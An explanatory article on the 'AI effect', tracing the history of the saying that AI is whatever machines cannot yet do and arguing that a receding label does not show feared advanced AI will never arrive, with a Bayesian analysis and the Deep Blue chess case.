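# Whether the label "AI" always recedes, and what that implies for fears of advanced AI

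## The claim that AI is always what machines cannot do yet

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a research field and, loosely, the machines it produces. John McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined the field as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". People who work in the field have remarked since at least 1971 that once a program reliably does something that seemed to need a mind, people eventually stop calling it AI. The AI effect is this tendency to stop counting an ability as AI, or as intelligence, once a machine has it.

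A pocket calculator does sums that offices once paid clerks to do by hand, and does them faster, but hardly anyone would call it AI. The same ability looked more impressive in the early days of computing. In the radio lecture *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) told BBC listeners that ordinary people who heard what the new computers could do tended to assume they must be a sort of brain. Turing added that most scientists were contemptuous of this view because they knew something of how the machines worked.

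The example does not quite fit the AI effect. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) defines the effect as people assuming that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then reclassifying the task once a machine succeeds. The public of 1951 may have done both with arithmetic, but the engineers did not. In his 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, recalled that the designers of the first computers regarded them only as machines for mindless calculation. A machine that nobody calls intelligent is an instance of the AI effect only if somebody earlier thought that its task required intelligence.

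Three claims get mixed up in discussions of the label "AI". The first, the label claim, is that the word always moves on to what machines cannot yet do, or to what people are not yet used to. The second, the never-arrives argument, has two forms. Some people infer from the label claim that the AI they hear warnings about will never seem to be here, because by the time it exists it will be ordinary software under another name. The bolder form concludes that such AI will never be here at all. The third claim is a reply to both forms, that a receding word does not show that advanced systems will stay unbuilt. Someone who accepts the label claim can still make this reply, because the label claim is about how people talk and the never-arrives argument is about what will happen.

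### The fears and the terms

Three fears are at issue. The first is that people will lose control of machines that outthink them. The second is catastrophe, meaning harm to whole societies or to the species through accident, misuse or a system that pursues its own aims. The third is that machines will displace human work on a mass scale. The first and third are as old as the field. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture of about 1951, Turing thought it probable that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He also expected opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up.

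These fears are all about capabilities. A capability is what a system can do, described without deciding whether to call it AI or intelligent. For example, "translates a contract from German" describes a capability, while "understands German" already partly judges whether the system is intelligent.

Narrow AI, also called weak AI, is a system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as a chess program or a spam filter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though writers differ over which people, which tasks and how close the match must be. A superintelligence would be far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Worries about controlling AI mostly concern AGI and superintelligence. Mass displacement of work might not require either, since enough narrow systems could cause it.

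An advanced system can be defined in a way that doesn't change over time. In *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey of the American public, the AI governance research group GovAI asked when machines would be able to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than today's median human at each. The word "today" keeps the standard the same even if the economy drops the tasks that machines have taken over, or if people get better or worse at them. This is a fixed criterion, a test whose conditions are written down before anyone knows the result. Moving the goalposts means changing a criterion after a machine has met it, to avoid the conclusion the criterion was meant to support.

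Definitions of plain "AI" are often less careful, and small differences in wording can determine whether the label recedes. The same survey, reported in GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, defined AI for respondents as computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that "usually require human intelligence", and listed translation among the current applications. If machines come to do nearly all translation, it will no longer usually require human intelligence, and by the letter of the definition it will drop out of AI. *Adopting AI* (2023), a study of public attitudes to autonomous systems, instead uses "tasks once thought to require human intelligence", a phrase it takes from a standard textbook. Under that wording translation can never drop out, because nothing that happens later changes what people once thought. Whoever writes the definition therefore partly decides whether the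 label recedes, often perhaps without noticing.

### Where the saying comes from

The label claim owes much of its popularity to a few one-liners. Their origins are mostly unsettled, though writers usually quote them as if they were known. Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, listed fifteen dated versions from 1971 to 2017 and noted that the idea is hard to trace because people can word it in so many ways.

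The earliest remark on the list is second-hand. In 1971 Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, credited the American researcher Bertram Raphael with saying that the term lumps together whatever "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". The attribution is reasonably good, since Raphael worked in the same small field and could have objected, though his own text would be better. The remark describes a research agenda. A field that studies unsolved problems will hand the solved ones to others, and this need not reflect any prejudice against machines. Michie did not treat the remark as a definition. His *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) gave the field's scientific goal as a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found", and for that reason he thought "artificial intelligence" was not an entirely suitable name. Such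 a theory would still cover a process after a program could carry it out.

The 1979 version is securely attributed to Pamela McCorduck, because she made the observation herself. She observed that every time somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics objected that this was not thinking. Her observation concerns critics of the field who withhold the word "thinking", while Raphael's remark concerned the researchers themselves.

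The best-known short form of the claim is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, a page of his own adages, Tesler writes that his actual words, in about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The date rests on Tesler's memory, but if it is right, the remark is older than Michie's report of Raphael. Tesler was making a point about human pride. Many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they think that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. Hofstadter's wording, which is the one most people quote, replaces "intelligence" with "AI" and so turns this into a remark about the name of a technology.

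The idea became a stock joke in the 1980s. Six of O'Toole's fifteen versions, all from 1982 to 1985, are anonymous: if it's useful, it isn't AI; if you can understand how it works, it isn't AI; if it works, it isn't AI. People in computing also signed their own versions, including Beau Sheil in 1983 and Severo Ornstein in 1985. Roger Schank and Larry Hunter wrote in 1985 that an AI idea in some sense stops being AI once somebody turns it into a useful system. A writer credited "If it works, it isn't AI" to the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum in 1988, but the credit is weak because the line had already been in print without a name for about four years.

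The version that now circulates most in books about AI is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", attributed to McCarthy. The earliest attribution O'Toole could find is from October 2011, just after McCarthy died. It appears in *John McCarthy*, a memorial post by the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, who wrote that he had heard McCarthy describe the phenomenon in those words. Meyer's account gives no date for the remark, and there is no known text by McCarthy to support it. O'Toole also found the line in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023), but these add little evidence because all three cite the same 2012 article by Moshe Vardi. McCarthy's written definition of AI, from 2007, does not exclude things once machines can do them.

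The McCarthy line reached three widely read books through an editorial by Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, the main magazine of the computing profession. In it, Vardi took one of the fears about advanced AI seriously. He granted that AI had proved much harder than its pioneers believed, but wrote that it had still made "inexorable progress" over fifty years. To Vardi, this suggested that Herbert Simon, another of AI's founders, may have been right to say that machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He therefore thought that the question whether the future needs us deserved an answer.

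More recent disputes concern other questions. Meyer (2026), in *yes ai is intelligent prove me wrong*, sees no evidence for critics' claim that modern AI is not intelligent. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people typically use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist, when it does not. If Bender is right, the claim that the label always recedes needs restating, because "AI" never referred to a settled set of techniques that successful ones could leave.

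### Solved, understood, familiar

The versions disagree about why a machine stops being called AI. Raphael, Tesler, Ornstein and McCarthy say it happens when the machine does the task or engineers have solved the problem. The jokes about usefulness add the condition that somebody has put the solution to use. Sheil and the anonymous wit of September 1982 say it happens once people understand how the thing is done, and other writers say it happens as people get used to the machine. Success, understanding and familiarity often come in quick succession, which is probably why people treat them as one explanation, but each explanation gives a different prediction about when a machine will lose the label.

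In 1948, Turing described how understanding a thing can stop us from seeing it as intelligent. This was seven years before the Oxford English Dictionary's first example of "artificial intelligence", a grant application from summer 1955, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. In the closing section of his report *Intelligent Machinery*, called "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", Turing wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain what it does and predict what it will do next, or if it seems to follow little plan, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them has found out its rules.

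On this account, whether people call a system AI depends on who they are. An engineer may stop calling it AI on the first day, while a customer may go on doing so for decades. In 1951, Turing described a similar disagreement about computers between scientists and the man in the street. Gonçalves reads the passage as a sign that Turing expected experts in particular to explain machine intelligence away, and thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as judges in his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The opposite mistake is the ELIZA effect, named after a simple chat program of the 1960s, in which people imagine intelligence where there is only a script.

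Turing took the point further in a 1952 BBC discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*. He said that as soon as we can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". We might then be tempted to define thinking as whatever mental processes we do not understand, he said, and making a thinking machine would mean making one that does interesting things without our really understanding how. Minsky later compared intelligence to the "unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear as soon as we discover them. In the 1982 essay, he similarly argued that the less a critic understands an artist's mind, the more creative the work seems. On this view, a machine that works well would still count as intelligent for as long as nobody could explain how it works.

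Familiarity is also distinct from understanding, and the best evidence for this comes from how people regard their own thinking. Minsky observed that we know as little about how we think of ordinary things as about how great artists work, maybe less. Yet we are "so accustomed to the marvels of everyday thought" that we never wonder about them until some unusual performance catches our attention. We have stopped wondering at everyday thought without coming to understand it, and people whose phones transcribe their speech are in much the same position.

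In the version of the label claim most directly relevant to fear, "AI" means whatever machines do that people are not yet comfortable with. Whether the label applies depends only on familiarity. This version has the weakest documented history, since none of O'Toole's fifteen entries mentions getting used to anything. It also predicts that a startling new machine will be called AI for as long as it startles people, which fits poorly with the idea that AI never seems to arrive.

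Turing, by contrast, expected that people who had lived with capable machines would be more willing to say that machines think. In the 1950 paper that introduced his test, he predicted that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

### The Stanford panel of 2016

The fullest institutional statement of the label claim, and the one that centres on familiarity, is in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a September 2016 report by Peter Stone and sixteen colleagues. They wrote it for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which convenes expert panels to report on the state of the field. In the passage *Defining AI*, they started from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's definition of intelligence as the quality that lets an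 entity function "appropriately and with foresight in its environment", and then asked whether a calculator is intelligent.

The panel answered that a calculator is slightly intelligent. It placed calculators and human brains on a single multidimensional spectrum, along with thermostats, cruise control, animal brains and programs that play the board game Go. On this view, the difference between a calculator and a brain is "not one of kind, but of scale, speed, degree of autonomy ...". But the panel added that simple devices like calculators bear little resemblance to today's AI, whose frontier has moved far ahead. The people Tesler described refuse to call anything intelligent once a machine can do it. The panel still counts the calculator as slightly intelligent and changes only what it calls "AI", because that word marks the edge of what developers are working on.

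The panel then described the AI effect as a sequence: AI brings a new technology into common use, people become accustomed to it, it "stops being considered AI", and newer technology emerges. The panel called this AI's "perennial fate" and predicted that the pattern would continue. It cited McCorduck's history in support but offered no count of cases. The prediction therefore deserves some weight as an extrapolation by well-placed insiders, but not as a measurement of how people use the word "AI".

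The panel then wrote that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue" and that its technologies get better in a continual, incremental way. This remark makes the passage attractive to anyone who wants reassurance. It is a claim about pace, while the preceding sentences were about naming, and neither claim supports the other. Machines could improve by small steps while everyone went on calling them AI, and a sudden breakthrough could become so ordinary within ten years that people stopped calling it AI. It is also not obvious that a gradual arrival is safe.

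In AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), the panel dismissed the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels as fictional and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". The panel was more guarded about work. It expected AI to replace people in some jobs, such as driving taxis and trucks, but in many fields to replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term. It also expected AI to create new jobs, which are harder to imagine in advance than the ones people will lose.

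The panel based its view on the machines of the day, not on the AI effect. It said that no "general purpose" AI then existed, that systems were specialised, and that each application took years of focused research and careful, one-off construction. The panel was looking about fifteen years ahead, and its statements about capabilities in 2016 can go out of date however people use the word "AI".

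## What follows from a word that moves

The never-arrives argument rarely gets more than a sentence from the people who make it. In full, it has four steps:

1. At any time, "AI" means whatever machines cannot yet do.
2. So at any time, AI is not here yet.
3. What people fear is AI.
4. So at any time, what people fear is not here yet.

The second step follows from the first. The fourth follows from the second and third only if "AI" has the same meaning in both, and it does not, a fault logicians call equivocation. In the first two steps, "AI" means "whatever is beyond current machines", a description that fits different things in different decades. In the third, it means a system with particular capabilities, such as the ability to outwit the people trying to control it or to do most paid work for less than human workers are paid.

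The argument still fails if "AI" keeps one meaning throughout. If "AI" means whatever machines cannot yet do, the third step is false. For example, if no machine could yet fold a fitted sheet, folding one would count as AI, but hardly anyone fears that. If "AI" means a system with particular capabilities, the first step is false, because a system that can design a dangerous virus can still do so after people stop calling it AI.

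The never-arrives argument also gets the order of "every" and "some" wrong. The label claim shows, at most, that for every time *t* there is some system *x* that people call AI and that does not exist at *t*. The argument requires a single system *x* that does not exist at any time. Similarly, at every minute of the day some train has yet to reach Paddington, but it does not follow that some train never gets there.

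"Tomorrow never comes" is true in the same way. "Tomorrow" always means the day after the current one, so it never arrives, although every date does. A tenant with rent due on 1 March can truthfully say on each day of February that tomorrow has not come, and will still owe the rent on 1 March. If the label claim is right, "AI" is like "tomorrow", and a feared system is like the date. The comparison is imperfect because dates are certain to arrive, and nobody knows that about any machine. It shows that a feared system could arrive even if the label "AI" always recedes, but it doesn't predict whether one will.

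The milder conclusion, that feared AI will never *seem* to be here, could mean that people will not call the system "AI" when it comes. That follows from the label claim, but it is no comfort to somebody who fears the system itself. The conclusion may instead mean that people will not notice what the system can do, which would be alarming if true. But that doesn't follow from the label claim, since people who have stopped calling a route planner AI still know that it can find the way.

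The first premise can also support a very different conclusion. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, argues that people deny a machine's intelligence only after it has succeeded at something. "Only after" is too strong, since the designers of the first computers never thought that calculation needed a mind. But Krašovec takes the pattern to show that people are wrong about machines that already exist, which is nearly the opposite of concluding that advanced AI will not arrive.

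In an interview that Appleton quotes, Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, recalled the old line that AI stops being AI as soon as it works. Russell called it accurate in some ways but a little unfair, since it would make AI "a field of continual failure". If whatever works no longer counts as AI, the field fails by definition, however capable machines become.

### Whether submarines swim

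The best-known reply along these lines is a joke from *The threats to computing science*, computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1984 keynote address to a conference in Austin, Texas. Dijkstra said that Turing had thought about how to settle whether machines can think, a question "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He spent most of the address complaining that the public expects too much of computers, and he attacked the "dogma" that machines can do whatever people do, only better and cheaper. He was not warning about dangerous machines.

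In *Ask Not Can Machines Think*, Peter Norvig (2015), then a director of research at Google, read the joke as a point about how people choose to use words and applied it to fear. Russian speakers say that submarines swim and English speakers do not, but this makes no difference to what submarines can do. The captain of a merchant ship in 1917 had the same reason to fear torpedoes in either language. Norvig therefore proposed asking what machines can do and whether to fear that. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld (2015) made the same distinction in *Yes, But*. He wrote that whether machines are intelligent is philosophically amusing but cannot be tested, while asking whether they are dangerous is prudent, "as it is for any technology".

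The three fears do not depend on whether a machine has experiences. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) answers people who say that only a conscious AI could be dangerous by pointing out that the risk does not require the system to experience anything. Experience may still matter for the word "think". If thinking involves having experiences, then "think" is not like "swim", because whether a machine thinks is a fact about the machine and not just a choice of words.

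Yampolskiy's paper lists sceptical arguments with replies, and one of them, "AI Doesn't Exist", is close to the never-arrives argument. According to this objection, recent advances are only statistics, mainly matrix multiplication and gradient descent (a procedure that adjusts a model's numbers little by little to reduce its errors), so calls to regulate AI are absurd. Yampolskiy answers that one can also describe crime as interactions of neurotransmitters and ion channels. Describing a system at a lower level does not change what it does. Similarly, if Bender is right that "AI" picks out no coherent set of technologies, people should state their fears system by system. Some fears may then look sillier than others, but the vagueness of the word does not refute any of them.

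Sometimes a single sentence uses both senses of "AI". The opening summary of the essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* says that although machines seem to be getting "much better at human jobs", true AI is "utterly implausible". Both claims may be correct, and the worry about mass job loss depends only on the first.

### Ten tasks

A feared system can arrive while everyone still truthfully says that AI is not here. In an invented example, ten tasks are ranked from easiest to hardest for machines. Engineers solve two of them every five years, and "AI" always means the tasks still unsolved. People fear a machine that can do the eighth task.

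| Year | Solved so far | What "AI" names | Can a machine do task 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | tasks 1 to 10 | no |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | tasks 3 to 10 | no |
| 10 | 1 to 4 | tasks 5 to 10 | no |
| 15 | 1 to 6 | tasks 7 to 10 | no |
| 20 | 1 to 8 | tasks 9 and 10 | yes |
| 25 | all ten | nothing on the list | yes |

Everyone accepts "AI is not here yet" until the feared machine arrives in year 20. They can keep accepting it for five more years, because tasks 9 and 10 are still unsolved. The sentence stays true the whole time, so it gives no warning. "No machine can do task 8" would have been far more useful, since it becomes false in year 20.

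If AGI means matching people on "most" intellectual tasks, and "most" means eight out of ten, then AGI also arrives in year 20 of the example. Critics can still cite the other two tasks as evidence that it is not the real thing.

After year 25 the list is empty. People might then add tasks that no human can do, and say "AI is not here yet" even though machines match them at everything on the original list. They might instead keep applying the word to the machines they have, or stop using it. The label claim is that "AI" always recedes, which requires an endless supply of unsolved tasks. The supply of hard problems in general may well be endless. But on Tesler's account people move the line to protect what is special about humans, so only tasks that humans can do would count, and machines could eventually do all of those.

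The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) used a similar picture in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and expected the label to stop moving. He imagined computing power as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. When the flood covered the lowlands, people did hail computers as "giant brains", but the impression faded, partly because the machines were so obviously stupid at everything else. Moravec thought that, at the rate it was then rising, the flood would cover the peaks within half a century. Machines would then be able to talk as intelligently as any human on any subject, and the presence of minds in them would be "self-evident".

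The date depends on extrapolating hardware progress, but the landscape is useful without it because it separates how hard a task is for machines from how dangerous the task is. Breaking into a computer network is dangerous but takes no hand-eye coordination. Machines could gain some feared abilities while most people still pointed to tasks machines couldn't do and said real AI was a long way off.

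### The pattern as evidence

An argument can fail as a proof and still provide evidence, as dark clouds are evidence of rain but don't prove that it will come. Perhaps the long record of the label "AI" receding makes advanced AI less likely, without ruling it out.

The standard way to check is Bayes' rule, which compares the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true with its probability if the hypothesis is false. Only the ratio of the two matters. Here the hypothesis is that somebody will build a system that meets some fixed criterion for advanced AI by 2100. If so, the label would very probably recede on the way, with a probability of, say, 0.9, as machines mastered one task after another and people got used to them. If nobody builds one by then, the probability that the label recedes might still be, say, 0.8, because machines would still master plenty of narrow tasks and people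 would get used to them.

Someone who sees a 50% chance that advanced AI is on the way can picture 200 possible worlds, 100 where it is and 100 where it isn't. The label recedes in 90 of the first hundred and 80 of the second. Of the 170 worlds where the label recedes, 90 have advanced AI on the way, which is about 53%, calculated as (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5). Seeing the label recede therefore raises this person's estimate by about three percentage points.

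The inputs are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them so long as both are high. Swapping the two gives 47%. Lowering the probability from 50% to 5% would require the label to be nineteen times as likely to recede if advanced AI were *not* coming. Since no probability exceeds one, the label could then have at most about a 5% chance of receding if advanced AI were coming. That is hard to believe, because a world on its way to advanced AI would have more solved tasks and so more occasions for people to move the label. Krašovec thinks people relatively rarely denied machines' intelligence when the machines were weak, and do so often now because the machines have become so much better. Krašovec bases this on reading critics, not on a count, but if this is right, it pushes the ratio a little further above one.

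Repeated retreats of the label "AI" add little evidence about whether advanced AI is coming, because they all come from the same habit of speech. Once somebody knows that people have this habit, the next retreat is about equally unsurprising either way. If ten retreats were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.8, they would together raise a probability of 50% to about 76%.

The label "AI" recedes from a task only after a machine can do it. Saying "chess doesn't count," for example, is a retreat only once a machine plays chess well. Someone who cites fifty years of receding labels as a comfort is therefore also citing evidence that machines kept gaining new abilities over that period.

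This run of successes may be weaker evidence than it looks, partly because a list of tasks that stopped being called AI leaves out the failures. People have no reason to reclassify a task that machines still cannot do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), lists some failed predictions. In 1958 the US Navy expected an early neural network to lead to a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 2016 *Business Insider* predicted ten million self-driving cars by 2020.

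Some of the successes may also be smaller than they sound. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche observed that early researchers judged a translation program by how far it fell short of perfection, while people reading foreign web pages judge it by how much better it is than no translation. Darwiche calls this "moving the goalposts", a phrase usually used to complain that critics have raised the standard, but here engineers and their customers have lowered it. Translation programs have improved since 2017, but it is still worth asking of any task on the list whether the machine did the task people originally had in mind.

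### Narrow machines and general ones

Kat Bailey's *Reframing the "AI Effect"* gives a more serious reason to doubt that solved tasks count for much. It proposes that people wrongly thought these tasks would require strong AI, meaning AI with human-level intelligence or better, when weak, or narrow, AI was enough. People use many abilities at once to play chess, so they naturally supposed that a machine would need all of them. Then Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do "absolutely nothing else". On this account, the critics who changed their standard for AI after 1997 were correcting a mistake about chess rather than being evasive.

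Bailey does not rely on the label claim, and objects to the slogan that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet because it makes strong AI look like a matter of time, as if one only had to keep crossing off tasks. The ten-task example works exactly that way, so Bailey would presumably reject it as a picture of the real world. It is still a good counterexample, since a counterexample to an inference only has to be possible, but it is no evidence that real tasks work that way. In terms of Bayes' rule, Bailey holds that narrow methods would have beaten Kasparov whether or not strong AI was on the way, so the likelihood ratio is one and the victory is no evidence either way.

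Mitchell revives a related objection from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the idea that AI research has been inching along a continuum with AI at the far end, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell lists the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence as the first of four fallacies in thinking about AI, and cites people who hailed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 each as a first step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus and Mitchell both see common sense as the obstacle. The novelist and columnist Cory Doctorow (2020) makes the same complaint about machine learning in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*.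 He sees no more of a path from machine learning to general AI than from better horse-breeding to the internal combustion engine.

The inference targeted by these objections is invalid. Even if calculators and brains lie on one spectrum, as the Stanford panel said, it does not follow that every improvement to calculators is a step towards a brain. The monkey is nearer the moon at the top of the tree, but this does not help it reach the moon, because it can climb no further than the treetop.

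Whether progress in machine learning will hit a limit is an empirical question, and the answer may have changed since 2021. In *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 blog post, gus1365199 notes that language models have since saturated CommonSenseQA, a test of common-sense knowledge. But Mitchell had already warned that such tests measure much less than their names suggest, so this result does not settle the question. The post also quotes Helen Toner's view that today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI but fall well short of others', which nobody could have said of Deep Blue. Bailey's distinction between problems that need strong AI and those that do not works well for a machine that only plays chess, but less well for one that does many unrelated things.

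Sorting problems into weak and strong AI has a further weakness. Bailey writes that once weak AI has solved a problem, "we just move it to the box on the left", where the weak-AI problems go. If strong AI is defined only by the tasks that remain unsolved, no success can count as progress towards it, and the label "strong AI" recedes in the way "AI" was said to. Gershenfeld drew the opposite lesson from much the same record. Computers succeeded at chess by analysing more moves, at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by storing more facts, and at translation by accumulating more examples. Gershenfeld concluded that the secret of AI is probably that there is no secret, and that intelligence is "a collection of really good hacks". If so, there may be no problems that need anything more. A list of solved tasks cannot settle this, because we would expect the same list under either view.

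It could help if sceptics said beforehand what narrow methods will fail at. The blog post borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Ptolemaic astronomers kept adding epicycles to explain planetary motions after the fact. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Newtonian astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it must be, and Neptune was found there. Both groups changed their theory to save it, but the Newtonians' change made a new prediction that could have failed. By this standard, a critic can fairly say that chess was the wrong test if they also propose a better one, rather than only ever explaining why the latest success doesn't count. Bailey's criterion of breadth, which Deep Blue failed because it could only play chess, is at least the beginning of such a test.

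### From no progress to no worry

Bailey concludes that because there is no simple progression from weak AI to strong, "we can stop worrying about a Superintelligence taking over the world". This does not follow, even if everything before it is right. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not superintelligence is coming should not change anyone's estimate of it. Somebody who thought superintelligence 30% likely before Deep Blue should still think it 30% likely afterwards, and Deep Blue does not help them decide whether 30% is worth worrying about. To justify "stop worrying", Bailey needs a separate argument that the starting probability was very low.

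The internal combustion engine in Doctorow's comparison did arrive. A horse breeder in 1850 could have known for certain that breeding horses would never produce an engine, and still have been badly mistaken to conclude that the trade was safe. Showing that one method cannot produce a technology shows only that the technology, if it comes, will come by another route, perhaps with less warning. Darwiche thought the successes of deep learning came nowhere near to justifying worry about doomsday, but he added in a footnote a remark by a colleague, Mike Wellman, that those successes had surprised people, which should be a reminder that advances in AI can come suddenly.

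Bailey's point must also apply to arguments that advanced AI is safe. One such argument is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, so there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI. Yampolskiy quotes it from Russell's list of remarks that AI researchers will regret. If a machine's mastery of a narrow task doesn't show how close general AI is, its harmlessness doesn't show how safe general AI would be either.

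Some of the fears do not depend on general AI. Each instance of Bailey's pattern is mildly bad news for anyone worried about jobs, because it adds to the work that narrow systems can take over. Darwiche wrote that even limited AI may bring risks to safety and employment. He thought these risks should be classed as "automation" and addressed through policy and regulation.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey of such arguments, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) list the lack of a clear path to AGI under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". They grant that current methods may not scale, but reply that this would leave more time to develop safety mechanisms, all of which may be needed. This is a fair reply to Bailey's last step, but less fair to Mitchell, who argues against overconfident forecasts and doesn't say that people should stop worrying.

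### The limits of the reply

The objections so far to the never-arrives argument remove one reason for confidence that advanced AI will not come, but they give no reason to think it will. The opposite argument, that machines have always succeeded eventually and so will reach superintelligence, would be just as bad, because a list of things machines have achieved includes only successes by definition. The steady timetable in the ten-task example was an assumption.

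Whether a new capability is dangerous depends on what the system aims at, who uses it, what it has access to and what people do to contain it. After setting aside the question of the word, Norvig doubted much of the case for fear, objecting that talk of an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". Norvig had spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and was fairly sure that a mind working a thousand times faster would not have found one either. Norvig also pointed out that no amount of intelligence can solve some computational problems. The Middle East example is selective, since speed does solve some problems, and a machine could be dangerous without being able to solve that one. But this is the right kind of argument, because it is about what machines could do. Norvig's most serious worry was unemployment and inequality,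 because earlier revolutions in work took generations and this one might take years.

Yampolskiy argues that if even the tiniest probability of superintelligence is multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", the mathematics seems to go against the sceptics. But every imaginable catastrophe has some tiny probability, and multiplying by infinity makes them all equally urgent, so the calculation gives no reason to work on one rather than another. The size of the probability matters, and it has to come from evidence about machines. On the invented figures used earlier, somebody who put advanced AI at 5% on other grounds, and then learned that the label always recedes, should now put it at 5.6%.

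## Historical cases: chess, algebra, expert systems and speech

What we can conclude from the label "AI" receding depends partly on how regularly it has receded. Writers on the AI effect often cite the same few cases: chess, symbolic algebra, expert systems, and the recognition of speech and printed characters. To show that someone changed their criterion in one of these cases, we need to know what that person's criterion was both before and after the machine succeeded. If an enthusiast in 1957 says that good chess takes thought, and a philosopher in 1997 says that it never did, the two disagree, but neither has changed their criterion.

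### Chess

Chess was an AI problem before the field was named. Korf (1997) points out in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that Claude Shannon published a paper on programming a computer to play chess in 1950. Herbert Simon promised in 1957 that a program would beat the world champion within ten years, and from about 1960 researchers repeated that promise almost continuously. Douglas Hofstadter came closer than these forecasts to proposing a test of intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person, and that it might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls finding it far-fetched even in 1979.

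IBM's Deep Blue only played chess. It searched a tree of its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the positions at the ends of the branches, then worked backwards, assuming each player would choose their best move. Alpha-beta pruning saved much of this work because once the program had found one reply that refuted a move, it could skip the other replies.

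*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by three of the machine's builders, describes the 1997 version, which had 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips. One processor searched the top of the tree of possible moves and passed positions to the others, which searched a few levels further and passed their positions to the chips. The chips searched the last levels and scored the results using about 8,000 features of a position, such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second.

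Deep Blue's search was only partly brute force, though people usually call it that. In three minutes it could examine every line to a depth of about twelve ply, where a ply is one move by one player. Its builders gave up roughly two ply of uniform depth so that it could follow forcing sequences, such as a check and the reply it compels, much further than other lines. They knew that strong human players calculate a few lines more deeply than any uniform search could reach.

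Deep Blue first played a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match 4–2. Its builders then decided that its search was good enough and spent most of the next year improving how it scored positions. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, Simon and Seirawan (1997) credit most of the improvement to chess knowledge. They explain that speed alone would not have helped much, because each extra ply (one move by one side) multiplied the positions to examine by four or five. Doubling the machine's speed therefore added only about half a ply.

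Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. In February 1996, when Deep Blue had won a single game, he told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought," and said he now realised that it didn't. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". The Spokesman-Review reprinted the *Times* report as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*.

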